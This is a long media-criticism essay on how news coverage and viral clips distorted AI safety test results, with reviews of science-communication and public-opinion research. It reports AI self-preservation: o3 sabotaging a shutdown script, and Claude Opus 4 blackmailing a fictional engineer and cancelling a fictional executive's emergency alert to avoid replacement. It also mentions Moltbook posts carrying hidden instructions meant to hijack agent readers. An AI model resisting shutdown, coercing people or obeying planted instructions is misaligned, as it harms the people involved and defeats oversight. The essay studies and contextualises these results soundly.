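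Green's essay in *When AI Says No* differs most from the test itself. He writes that researchers told o3 to complete a task and then shut itself down, and that the model completed the task but sabotaged the shutdown script in 79% of runs. He concludes that it had, "in effect, refused to die". In the real test, the shutdown threatened to interrupt unfinished work, and the 79% came from runs in which nobody had told o3 how to respond to a shutdown.

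Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* had tested something very close to the situation that Green describes. It rebuilt Palisade's test and, in one version, asked the models to shut down only after they had finished the problems. o3 complied in all 500 runs, so Green had attached the most alarming figure to a kind of situation in which o3 did as it was asked.

Intelligibberish's *OpenAI's o3 Sabotaged Its Own Kill Switch 79 Times Out of 100* (2026) makes a simpler version of the same mistake. It places the 79 after the instruction to allow the shutdown, which makes o3 look about eleven times as disobedient as it was. The slip is easy to make because the figure comes one paragraph before the instruction in Palisade's July write-up.

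| Statement | Where it appears | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 blocked the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs with the instruction to allow it, and in 79 of 100 without | Palisade's counts | Yes |
| o3 "sabotaged" the mechanism despite the instruction | Palisade's opening post | Yes for 7 runs in 100, but the verb implies an intent that the test did not measure |
| o3 "was explicitly told to shut down" | Live Science, headline | No, the prompt told it to allow a shutdown |
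| o3 "refused" | Live Science, headline | Only for 7 runs in 100 |
| The models "occasionally" sabotage the mechanism | Live Science, text | Yes |
| o3 had completed its task | Green | No, problems remained |
| o3 sabotaged the script in 79% of runs | Green | Only for runs without any instruction about a shutdown |

Even a correct number can mislead if a news story leaves out the definition behind it. Palisade counted only successful interference, and found none by Gemini 2.5 Pro with the instruction in place. Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem, including just looking through the computer's files. By that standard, the same model failed in 16% of 1,000 runs with a similar instruction. A headline writer could describe either result as obedience or refusal, depending on which team's definition they used.

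### Fortune on the blackmail test

The day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Fortune published an article titled *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down* (Nolan, 2025). The headline did not mention a test, so someone who read only the headline could reasonably have pictured a real engineer at Anthropic with a real affair.

Nolan corrected that impression almost at once in the article. Her opening summary said that the test was fictional, and further down she explained that the scenario left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. She also wrote that the testers had prompted the model to consider long-term consequences. These are the main caveats a specialist would want, and few of the shutdown stories included as many.

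Nolan wrote that the model turned to blackmail in "most" of the scenarios, but left out the system card's figure of 84%. She opened by writing that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". The present tense makes this sound like a habit the model has outside the test. But some of the wording that attributes mental states to the model came from Anthropic. In a passage that Nolan quoted, the system card described blackmail of "people it believes are trying to shut it down".

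Fortune's next story, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), covered Anthropic's June study of 16 models. The headline inaccurately attached the 96% to situations in which the models' "goals or existence" came under threat. For Claude Opus 4, the figure came from runs with both pressures at once. Nolan also made the same mistake as Salib by giving DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, when it was the lowest only among the five models in Anthropic's opening chart. However, she included the most important caveat further down, quoting Anthropic's warning that it had "deliberately constructed scenarios with limited options".

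### What research on science news found

Researchers have studied this kind of loss in health and psychology, where the path from paper to news story is similar. None of the three studies described here covered AI tests, so they can suggest where distortion might occur in AI news but not how much there is.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (BMJ, 2014), Sumner and colleagues examined whether exaggeration starts in newsrooms. They compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 related news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper. They found exaggerated advice to readers in 40% of the releases, exaggerated claims about cause and effect in 33%, and exaggerated conclusions about humans from animal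 research in 36%.

News stories largely followed the press releases. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. For claims about humans based on animal research, the figures were 86% and 10%. The study was observational, so part of the link may arise because press officers and reporters are tempted to exaggerate the same findings. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage.

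A later trial tested whether better press releases lead to better news. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams and colleagues (2019) worked with nine press offices and randomly assigned 312 health press releases to groups. They matched the strength of the main claim to the evidence in one group, added an explicit caveat about cause and effect in another, did both in a third, and left a control group unchanged. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

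Caveats appeared in 15% of the stories about releases assigned a caveat and in 10% of the stories about the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was weak because press officers did not always follow the assignment, and some releases in the other groups contained caveats anyway. When the researchers sorted releases by what they contained, caveats appeared in 20% of the stories about releases with a caveat and in practically none of the rest. This second comparison was not randomised, but reporters are unlikely to pass on a caveat that the release left out. Even when the release included one, about four in five stories omitted it. The caveats did not noticeably reduce coverage. Of the releases assigned a caveat, 53% made the news, compared with 56% of the others.

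If AI news works in a similar way, the first post of a thread deserves as much care as the report itself. Palisade could have included "in 7 of 100 runs" in its first post. Some reporters would have dropped the number anyway, but those who wrote quickly from that post would have seen it.

The third study concerns generic statements, which describe a whole kind of thing without saying how many or when, as in "dogs bark" or "models blackmail". *Generic language in scientific communication* (DeJesus and colleagues, PNAS, 2019) examined 1,149 psychology articles from 11 journals and found at least one generic statement of results in 89% of them. Scientists used such statements more often in the short list of highlights than in the longer abstract. In three further studies, 1,578 participants judged findings stated generically to be more important and more widely applicable than findings stated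 in a more limited way, such as "some people did X".

Generic sentences are hard to correct because a few exceptions do not make them false. Models that never resisted shutdown don't disprove "AI models resist shutdown", just as a silent dog doesn't disprove "dogs bark". The title of Salib's commentary, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, goes further. "AI" refers to the systems in one set of simulations, and "you" to a fictional executive. The word "might" hedges the claim, and the first line under the title mentions simulations, but the title on its own turns a result about particular models into a prediction about the reader.

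The shutdown research supports a much narrower claim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models in Palisade's research could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Headline writers can most easily drop the word "some", though much of the finding's meaning depends on it.

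### What studies of AI coverage count

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After the launch, attention to AI rose tenfold and the articles linked AI more closely with danger. The kinds of threat and the human traits that writers ascribed to AI also changed.

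The study analyzed individual sentences that mention AI. That works well for tracking vocabulary, but it would miss much of what matters in a story about a test. If one sentence reports that an AI blackmailed an engineer and the next explains, without mentioning AI, that the engineer was fictional, the analysis includes only the first.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which AI risks were covered in 42,853 articles, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 news sites in 27 countries. It used a language model to summarise the harms the articles described. Societal risks received the most coverage, and existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. So fear of extinction or machine takeover did not dominate AI coverage in those years.

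*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, used 31,252 articles from 115 sites in six countries over the same period. Its largest category was "socioeconomic and environmental" risks. The team's other study had environmental risks at the bottom, largely because the researchers drew the categories differently. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most attention to malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones to socioeconomic and environmental risks. Paywalls and missing pages kept out most of the articles the team had identified, so the sample leans towards free news.

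All three collections end before May 2025 and contain none of the stories about Claude Opus 4 or o3. The researchers also did not set out to check articles against the reports behind them or to measure how readers reacted. Someone could check articles about AI tests by repeating the BMJ study's method, with system cards and threads in place of papers and press releases. Until then, the traced examples show that errors happen, but not how common they are.

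### Who gains from a striking result

Developers have mixed motives for publishing alarming results. Candour can earn trust, and some laws now require it, but it can also bring bad press. Anthropic published a full report on Claude Opus 4, so its model got the blackmail headlines. Google and OpenAI, as Nolan reported, had recently been criticised for late or missing model cards. A month later, Anthropic tested other companies' models too, which made the problem look like the industry's rather than Claude's. Those tests were useful science, and they also helped Anthropic, whether or not alarm sells AI, as some critics suspect.

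Independent testers depend on attention more directly. In an appeal to donors for 2026, Palisade Research lists coverage of its work by Time, the Wall Street Journal, the BBC, Fox News, CNN and others. It says it has about seven months of funds left and that a grant would match donations up to $1,133,000. It also describes its shutdown research as a "compelling, concrete example of the control problem" for policymakers. A result that journalists ignored would be less useful both for raising money and for explaining the problem to policymakers.

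This gives Palisade a reason to lead with the short version of its result, though it does not make the result wrong, and Palisade published its code and transcripts for anyone to check. In the appeal, Palisade says that some AI agents "resist being shut down even when instructed otherwise", but does not give a rate. Further down, it writes that current behavioural research mostly yields "existence proofs", demonstrations that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions. That describes the finding better than most of the press coverage does, but few people outside the field are likely to read it. Palisade also plans to hire science communicators and is exploring ways to brief journalists on technical details, which could improve accuracy as well as reach.

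The short version reached Congress. Palisade quotes Representative Scott Perry, who told a House hearing that, according to Palisade's research, the AI "has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. "On occasion" is closer to Palisade's counts than "refused" was. The talk of goals matches Palisade's appeal, where it writes that models resisted being turned off to continue pursuing "their goals", although the testers had set them the task of finishing the maths problems. Perry also used a longer source at least once. He submitted Apollo Research's report on scheming to a House Oversight Committee hearing on 5 June 2025, according to the hearing record, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

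The blackmail result came up later that month at a hearing on competition with China. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi reports that Representative Neal Dunn asked Clark, Anthropic's witness, about the test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark answered that safety testing might reduce such risks. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better". A vivid test result helps a politician raise a complicated subject in a few minutes, and it is useful to reporters for the same reason.

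Newsrooms work under time pressure and need readers to click. Live Science gave the shutdown story to its trending news writer and published before OpenAI had replied to a request for comment. Nolan asked Anthropic for comment outside working hours, and Fortune published the June story without a reply. A headline competes with the others on the page, so the qualifications go into the text. Coverage can mislead without anyone intending it to, because a tester opens with the most striking true sentence, an editor shortens it, and the next writer starts from the shortened version.

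Testers and editors may also overestimate how much attention they would lose by being accurate. In the health studies, exaggeration brought little extra coverage, and caveats reduced coverage only slightly. No one has run the equivalent trial with AI stories, and the results may differ because much of the appeal of these stories lies in the idea of a machine with a will of its own.

### An accurate headline of the same length

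Live Science used 13 words: "OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down — and it refused". An accurate version needs no more:

**Told to allow shutdown, OpenAI model blocked it in 7 of 100 tests**

This wording keeps the disobedience, which is the news, but corrects the description of the instruction, gives the rate and makes clear that the behaviour occurred in tests. "Blocked" describes what happened to the shutdown without suggesting why. The article's first sentence could then add that the model was solving maths problems at the time and blocked the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt did not ask it to allow one.

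## How clips and screenshots lose their context

Clips and screenshots usually circulate without the surrounding conversation, and whoever posts one writes a new caption. A reader who doubts a headline, by contrast, can open the article. In February 2026, people shared a short video of an Anthropic executive describing a published test result as if it were breaking news about a machine willing to kill. Shortly before that, people had shared screenshots of AI agents that seemed to be plotting in secret. Two of these were traced to people selling software, and a third may show a post that never existed.

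### What McGregor said in Sydney

Daisy McGregor, who leads Anthropic's policy work in the UK, spoke at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Sydney Dialogue conference on 4 December 2025. She shared the stage with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI expert who puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity close to 100%. David Wroe, the event's convenor, hosted the discussion. The clip probably comes from this session, although the news stories about it do not give the panel's date.

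The Hans India's *Claude AI's Shutdown Simulation Sparks Fresh Concerns Over AI Safety* reproduces the exchange. McGregor said a model "has extreme reactions" if told it will be shut off, and could blackmail the engineer responsible if given the chance. The host then asked, "ready to kill someone, wasn't it?" McGregor answered "Yes yes" and called this a massive concern. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that she also said Anthropic had published the research.

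The most alarming words were therefore the host's, and McGregor agreed with them. They referred to the scenario in which a model could cancel the emergency alert for a trapped, fictional executive. Specialists had already described that test in similar language. In a 2025 commentary for LawAI, Salib wrote that the models "opted to kill Kyle" and called DeepSeek-R1 the "most murderous" of them. Unlike people who saw the clip, Salib's readers had the scenario in front of them when they read those words.

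*Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025), the organiser's own account in The Strategist, presents McGregor as the optimist on the panel. She said she was far less worried than a few years earlier, when AI was improving in large jumps and governments had no expertise in it. She said governments had since done a lot of work behind the scenes, such as testing models before release. The account leaves out the exchange about killing, so its readers got a much more reassuring impression of her than people who saw only the clip, in which she came across as an insider raising the alarm.

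### From "breaking" news to "death threats"

Green writes in *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* that ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, posted the clip on X in early February 2026 and that it got 3.7 million views. The other accounts do not confirm the view count, and a view does not mean that someone watched to the end.

On 11 February an account in the name of Dom Lucre posted the exchange with a caption that began "BREAKING" and kept the words "in testing". The account claimed that McGregor had "just revealed" that Claude was willing to blackmail and kill to avoid being shut down. McGregor had actually spoken ten weeks earlier, about research Anthropic had published the previous June.

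NDTV embedded that post and called the news a "startling new revelation". Two paragraphs later it explained that McGregor had spoken the year before and that the video had resurfaced. It went on to say that the emails were fictional and that Anthropic had tested 16 models, but it did not explain what the killing consisted of. NDTV also wrote that Claude had been "planning the murder of an engineer", which merges two scenarios. The engineer was the blackmail target in the system card, while the person whose life was at stake in the later study was an executive. The mistake is easy to make from the clip alone, because McGregor mentioned an engineer just before the host asked about killing "someone". The Hans India merged the tests differently, quoting the blackmail message as one that Claude had sent to an engineer, although the recipient in Anthropic's study was the executive.

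Shorter retellings left out more of the context. Chaudhary (2026), a one-paragraph summary titled *Anthropic exec says Claude threatened to kill engineer*, ran on the news app Inshorts on 13 February and did not mention a test. Digital Leadership Associates mentioned "recent testing" in a blog post, but wrote that Claude had responded to a shutdown with "blackmail and death threats". McGregor had not spoken of death threats, and cancelling an alert is not a death threat.

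Other alarming news from the same week became attached to the clip. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, had announced his resignation on 9 February in a letter that said the world was in peril. Chaudhary added "due to AI", but in the passage that Green quotes, Sharma wrote that the peril was "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a whole series of connected crises.

The Hans India also reported that a newer Claude model had seemed willing to support the creation of chemical weapons. That finding came from a separate risk assessment. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the models had done so "in small ways" and in certain settings where they operated a computer. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low but not negligible. The Hans India left out both qualifications, and its readers could easily assume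 that the chemical weapons and blackmail findings came from the same investigation.

It is unclear whether Anthropic ever replied to the clip itself. The News International's *Claude AI shutdown simulation sparks fresh AI safety concerns* refers to a later "update" in which the company said that the behaviour occurred in tightly controlled exercises. The Hans India and Green also say Anthropic stressed this context. None of the three quotes a spokesperson on the subject or dates the statement, so they may be paraphrasing what Anthropic wrote in 2025. Green mentions a spokesperson's comment, but it is about Sharma's departure. None of them includes a comment from ControlAI on why it posted the clip or whether it considered adding the background.

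### A true result without its conditions

What McGregor confirmed was true of the tests. Claude Opus 4 had cancelled the alert in most of the runs that combined a threat with a conflict of goals, so a plain "no" to the host would have been false. But viewers could not tell from the clip that the emergency was invented, that other companies' models had also cancelled the alert, or that one Claude model never had.

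Another problem was that McGregor and Lucre described the behaviour of older models in the present tense. McGregor said that the model "has" extreme reactions, and Lucre's caption said that Claude is willing to blackmail and kill. By Anthropic's account, the newer models pass the blackmail test.

In May 2026, three months after the clip circulated, Anthropic blamed stories about evil AI for the blackmail, and some coverage again left out that the blackmail took place in a simulation. *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) does not mention the simulation in its headline. The Next Web made the setting clear in its first sentence, which used the word "fictional" three times, for the company, the executive and the affair.

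Green blames the format in which Anthropic first published the result, a 120-page system card that few users will read. He compares the company to a car manufacturer that discloses a dangerous airbag in the technical specifications instead of recalling the car. He has a point about system cards, but Anthropic's June 2025 study and Fortune's articles had offered plainer accounts months before the clip lost its context, so another plain account would not necessarily have helped.

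The test was also easy to retell, and this may have been deliberate. An unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce "results that are visceral enough to land with people", above all policymakers (quoted in Willison 2026). This is one person's account, and Anthropic's published reasons were about early warning. If that account is right, the clip had the intended visceral effect, but it reached the public without the briefing that a policymaker would get.

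In March 2026 a similar claim spread on much weaker evidence. OECD's *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude a hypothetical question and received a logical justification for killing a human who stood in the way of its goal. Elon Musk called the exchange "troubling". The evidence was one answer to one question, with no experiment, count or comparison condition. People who remembered the McGregor clip could still have taken the answer as confirmation.

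### The screenshots from Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It looked like the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents could post, and people could only watch. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a user's computer and online. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete.

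The Moltbook posts that caused the most alarm were about secrecy. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) describes widely shared screenshots in which agents proposed a language only they could understand, asked why they used English at all, or wanted "private spaces" away from people. The New York Post ran a headline claiming that bots were "plotting humanity's downfall". Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, called Moltbook one of the most incredible things resembling a science-fiction "takeoff" that he had seen.

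Harlan Stewart looked into where three of the most popular screenshots came from. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so he had no obvious motive to play the story down. He found that two of the posts were linked to human accounts that marketed messaging apps for AI. The third post, which proposed private communication, may never have existed on the site.

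This correction also became more definite as others repeated it. On 2 February Brown wrote that the third post "may have never existed". A day later, Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, wrote that it "didn't actually exist", and by 7 February Li was referring to plural "posts" that did not exist. The link to marketers should also be treated with caution, because a bot whose owner sells a messaging app could have produced its post without the owner's help, although the commercial motive makes that harder to believe.

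In Moltbook's first days, nobody could rule out that a human had written any given post. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, discovered that every agent's access keys were in a publicly readable database, so anyone could post as any agent. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, or roughly 88 agents each. Even an authentic screenshot was therefore weak evidence of what an AI agent had done by itself.

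### Telling people from agents

Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to separate human from machine activity by looking at the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes its posts less regular. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the mean gap. A result below 0.5 indicates regular posting, and one above 1 suggests that a person intervened.

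Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% had timing that looked regular, 36.8% had timing that looked irregular, and the rest were in between. Li then traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, to the agents that started them. Three of these agents had irregular timing, one had a mixed pattern, and two had posted too little to classify.

Li's abstract describes the viral stories as "overwhelmingly human-driven", which is stronger than these six cases allow. Only four of the originators could be classified. Among four agents drawn at random from those with enough posts to classify, three or more would have irregular timing about one time in seven. The result is consistent with human prompting but does not establish it. Li's other finding, that none of the six stories began with a clearly autonomous agent, is better supported.

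Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, which gave Li a further check. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the idea that agents with irregular timing had attentive owners, but it does not show that the owners wrote the posts or suggested the topics.

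Part of Moltbook was real, and Li argues against dismissing it as a fabrication. Tens of thousands of agents read and answered one another, on a much larger scale than in any earlier experiment. But their conversations were shallow. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and four accounts produced 32% of all comments. Other work that Li cites found that about a third of messages were copies of popular templates.

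Kahn's explanation for the secrecy posts does not depend on who typed them. The agents ran on models that had finished training and were not learning from Moltbook. Such a model is likely to ask for a private channel on a site that looks like Reddit, because its training text includes a lot of science fiction and many people asking to continue a conversation in private. Kahn adds that the distinction between plotting and imitating a plot matters less once an agent can act on someone's computer. One analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions intended to hijack agents that read them. This danger was better documented than the secret language, and it put the data of the agents' owners at risk.

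### The Facebook bots of 2017

The story of AI systems inventing a secret language was not new. In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not sticking to English, so the chatbots drifted into a shorthand. By Kahn's account, a line such as "i i can i i i everything else" meant something like "I'll have three, and you have everything else".

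Facebook's researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and then continued the research. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and many reports suggested that the company had acted out of fear. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Kahn that people were reacting to Moltbook in the same way, by looking for intention in things that have a mechanical explanation. He also suspected that the Moltbook posts were "an echo of an echo of an echo", because the agents had learned from text that included the old coverage.

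The 2017 Facebook story has more in common with the McGregor clip than with Moltbook, though Kahn presents it as a precedent for Moltbook. The bots did develop a shorthand, and other researchers have since seen similar effects, but the press got the reason for the change wrong. Calling the story a hoax would also have been a mistake.

### What a correction has to do

Calling the McGregor clip fake would also be false, and anyone who looked up the study would find out. A useful correction would add the missing conditions: "In a 2025 test with an invented company, Claude and other models blackmailed an executive and, in a separate scenario, cancelled his emergency alert." The problem with the Moltbook screenshots is where they came from. Anyone correcting them should say only that the agent's owner sells a messaging app, or that nobody has found the post. Claiming that people wrote everything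 on Moltbook would go beyond the evidence.

Misleading uses of genuine material are common in other fields. *Types, Sources, and Claims of COVID-19 Misinformation* (Brennen, Simon and colleagues, 2020) examined 225 items that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. Of these, 59% twisted or recontextualised existing and often true material, and 38% were complete fabrications. The first group accounted for 87% of the social media interactions in the sample. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so these shares may not hold for misinformation in general.

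*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 participants. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it, but video had much less of an advantage in changing their attitudes. This suggests that the clip was especially good at convincing people that McGregor had said those words, which was true, but it didn't show what the words referred to.

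Accurate but misleading items can also do more total harm than falsehoods, because fact-checkers rarely flag them. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments with data on how many people saw each link. It estimated that unflagged links that encouraged doubt about COVID-19 vaccines reduced intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged links did. Flagged links did more damage per view, but far fewer people saw them. One widely seen item was an accurate Chicago Tribune story about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination.

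Corrections work, but people often continue to be influenced by the original claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had participants read about a warehouse fire, including a report of flammable materials in a closet. Participants who then learned that the closet had been empty still tended to blame those materials. They did so less when the correction also included another cause, such as arson. Similarly, telling people that a marketer's bot posted a Moltbook message gives them another explanation for it, which they don't get if they are told only that the message is misleading.

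Estimates of how much a falsehood still influences people after it is corrected differ widely. In *Debunking* (2017), Chan, Jones and colleagues pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found a large lasting effect, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person who saw a falsehood and its correction would lean further towards the falsehood than a person who saw neither in roughly 70 to 77 of 100 such pairs. If the correction had worked completely, the figure would be 50. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020), Walter and Tukachinsky found a correlation of only 0.05 among 6,527 participants, which corresponds to about 53 pairs in 100. The two reviews drew on different sets of experiments, so neither figure can safely be applied to a new subject such as AI tests.

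Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well when the original claim came from a credible source, when people have heard it repeatedly, and when the correction comes late. All three conditions applied to the clip, which showed a company executive, was shared by many accounts, and concerned research whose details most viewers had never seen. They found that corrections work better when they come from whoever spread the claim, so a follow-up from ControlAI or Lucre's account would probably have worked better than a statement from Anthropic, which viewers might have discounted as damage control.

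No published experiment appears to have tested corrections of stories about AI safety tests. The studies above mostly corrected false statements about fires, health or politics, whereas the clip left out the fact that the company was invented. An experiment could show people the clip with and without a sentence saying so, and measure separately what they think happened and how afraid they are, since someone may accept that Kyle never existed and still be frightened that a machine cancelled his alert.

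## What lay readers believe about AI systems

When people read that an AI deceived its testers, they use what they already believe about AI to answer questions the story leaves open, such as whether the machine was broken, was following orders or wanted something. Several large surveys from 2024 to 2026, most of them American, suggest that few people have a settled theory of what a chatbot is.

### What people think AI can do

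*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults. Some questions were about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that create text or images. The percentages in the table include people who agreed or disagreed only somewhat.

| Generative AI systems ... | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
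|---|---|---|---|
| can only do what humans tell them to do | 41.5 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| can distinguish what is true and false | 25.6 | 25.9 | 48.4 |
| can distinguish what is right and wrong | 20.2 | 24.1 | 55.6 |
| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22.3 | 25.0 | 52.8 |
| should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65.3 | 23.5 | 11.3 |

Just 7.4% of respondents strongly agreed that a system can only do what humans tell it to do, and a third disagreed. Anyone who firmly believes the statement has to explain a disobedient model by a fault or a hidden instruction, because the statement implies that a system cannot disobey.

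Eom and colleagues conclude that Americans see generative AI as having limited agency. The item on supervision is weak evidence for this because it is about AI making the *right* decisions unsupervised. People who think AI can't act alone would disagree with it, but so would people who expect AI to act alone and do damage. The introduction to these questions may also have influenced the answers, since it described generative AI as "a tool that can produce unique and original creations".

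Nearly two-thirds wanted AI systems to be held responsible for their decisions. The percentages imply that at least 7% of respondents agreed both with this and with the statement that AI only does what it is told. Perhaps they meant that the company should be held responsible, or perhaps they had never needed to reconcile the two ideas.

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes. In the same survey, 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definite, and just 14.9% thought that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way. Many readers can therefore explain a story about a lying model as another mistake. That explanation is sometimes correct, but it does not fit a test in which a model breaks a rule and then hides what it did.

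People also overestimate how much they know about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults from July and August 2026. In it, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents then judged 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, and their average score was 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

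Daily AI users in the survey scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. One of the researchers concluded that use seems to raise confidence faster than knowledge. The survey can't establish that, because people who already feel confident may use AI more. The sample also wasn't random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that daily chatbot users will understand a shutdown test better than other people.

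People compare AI to many different things when they describe it in their own words. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors from the American public and sorted them into types, including tools, assistants, search engines and brains. About 10% of the answers compared AI to a brain and 9% to a search engine. One person called it "a very smart scientific calculator with access to the internet". Another called it a computer that was actively thinking.

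### Whether people think AI has a mind

Psychologists who study how people attribute minds usually separate agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as fear or pain. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews this work and finds that people attribute some of both to AI, but more agency than experience. A reader can therefore believe that a chatbot schemed to avoid a shutdown without believing it was afraid.

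People often attribute only a little mind to AI systems. In one study the review describes, participants rated every AI in the study as having less agency than a frog. But the ratings change easily. In another study, people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing three short prompts and its replies. A screenshot of a model's threat could plausibly have the same effect, since it is also a sample of fluent text.

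The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has surveyed Americans since 2021 about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presented the first results and described them as the first nationally representative data on the subject. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported that in the late 2024 survey of 1,099 people, 17% believed sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% did not, and 38% were not sure.

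Other surveys seem to give different answers, largely because of how they word the question. In 2024, Colombatto and Fleming asked people to rate the extent to which ChatGPT has experiences, on a scale from 0 to 100. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that two-thirds of the participants gave a rating above zero, but the median was only 16. A headline saying that most people think ChatGPT may be conscious would be accurate, but it would hide how low most of the ratings were. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more experience to it.

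In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults how likely it was that any AI system had subjective experience at the time, meaning a point of view of its own from which it perceives and feels things (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16%, which suggests that a minority thought it fairly likely. For 2034, the median was 30%.

Readers may fear an AI system more if they believe it has feelings. In the same survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. The question was hypothetical, though, and both the public and the AI researchers surveyed were divided on whether such systems would treat people more morally.

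An AI's claims about itself persuade people less than one might expect. In an experiment by Allen and Caviola, also described in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, participants talked with an AI that claimed to be sentient. Their average rating of its sentience rose from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100, and most treated its claims as pretence. Readers may be similarly sceptical of a chatbot that begs not to be switched off, but less sceptical of a report that a chatbot blackmailed someone, because the report describes an action and usually comes from a company or a newspaper.

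### Whether people expect a smarter machine to be kinder

A reader's reaction to a misbehaving model also depends on how they expected it to behave. Some philosophers of AI hold that intelligence and goals can vary independently, a claim called the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a chess program would not start to care about hungry people just because it got better at chess. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) report nine studies with 3,895 participants that tested whether lay people share this view.

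Participants read about either an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In some studies, one group read about a very intelligent version of the character and another group read about a very unintelligent one. In others, a breakthrough in machine learning suddenly made OmegaAI far more intelligent, or a pill did the same for Tom, and participants gave ratings before and after the change.

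Participants expected both an AI system, OmegaAI, and a man, Tom, to be more moral if they became more intelligent. Myers and Everett separated moral competence, such as knowing the norms, from moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm, because a smarter system might well be better at predicting which acts people consider wrong. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals were. Expected competence rose most, but expected motivation rose too. In one study with 362 participants, expected moral motivation rose by about one standard deviation for OmegaAI when a breakthrough made it more intelligent, and by about half a standard deviation for Tom when a pill made him more intelligent.

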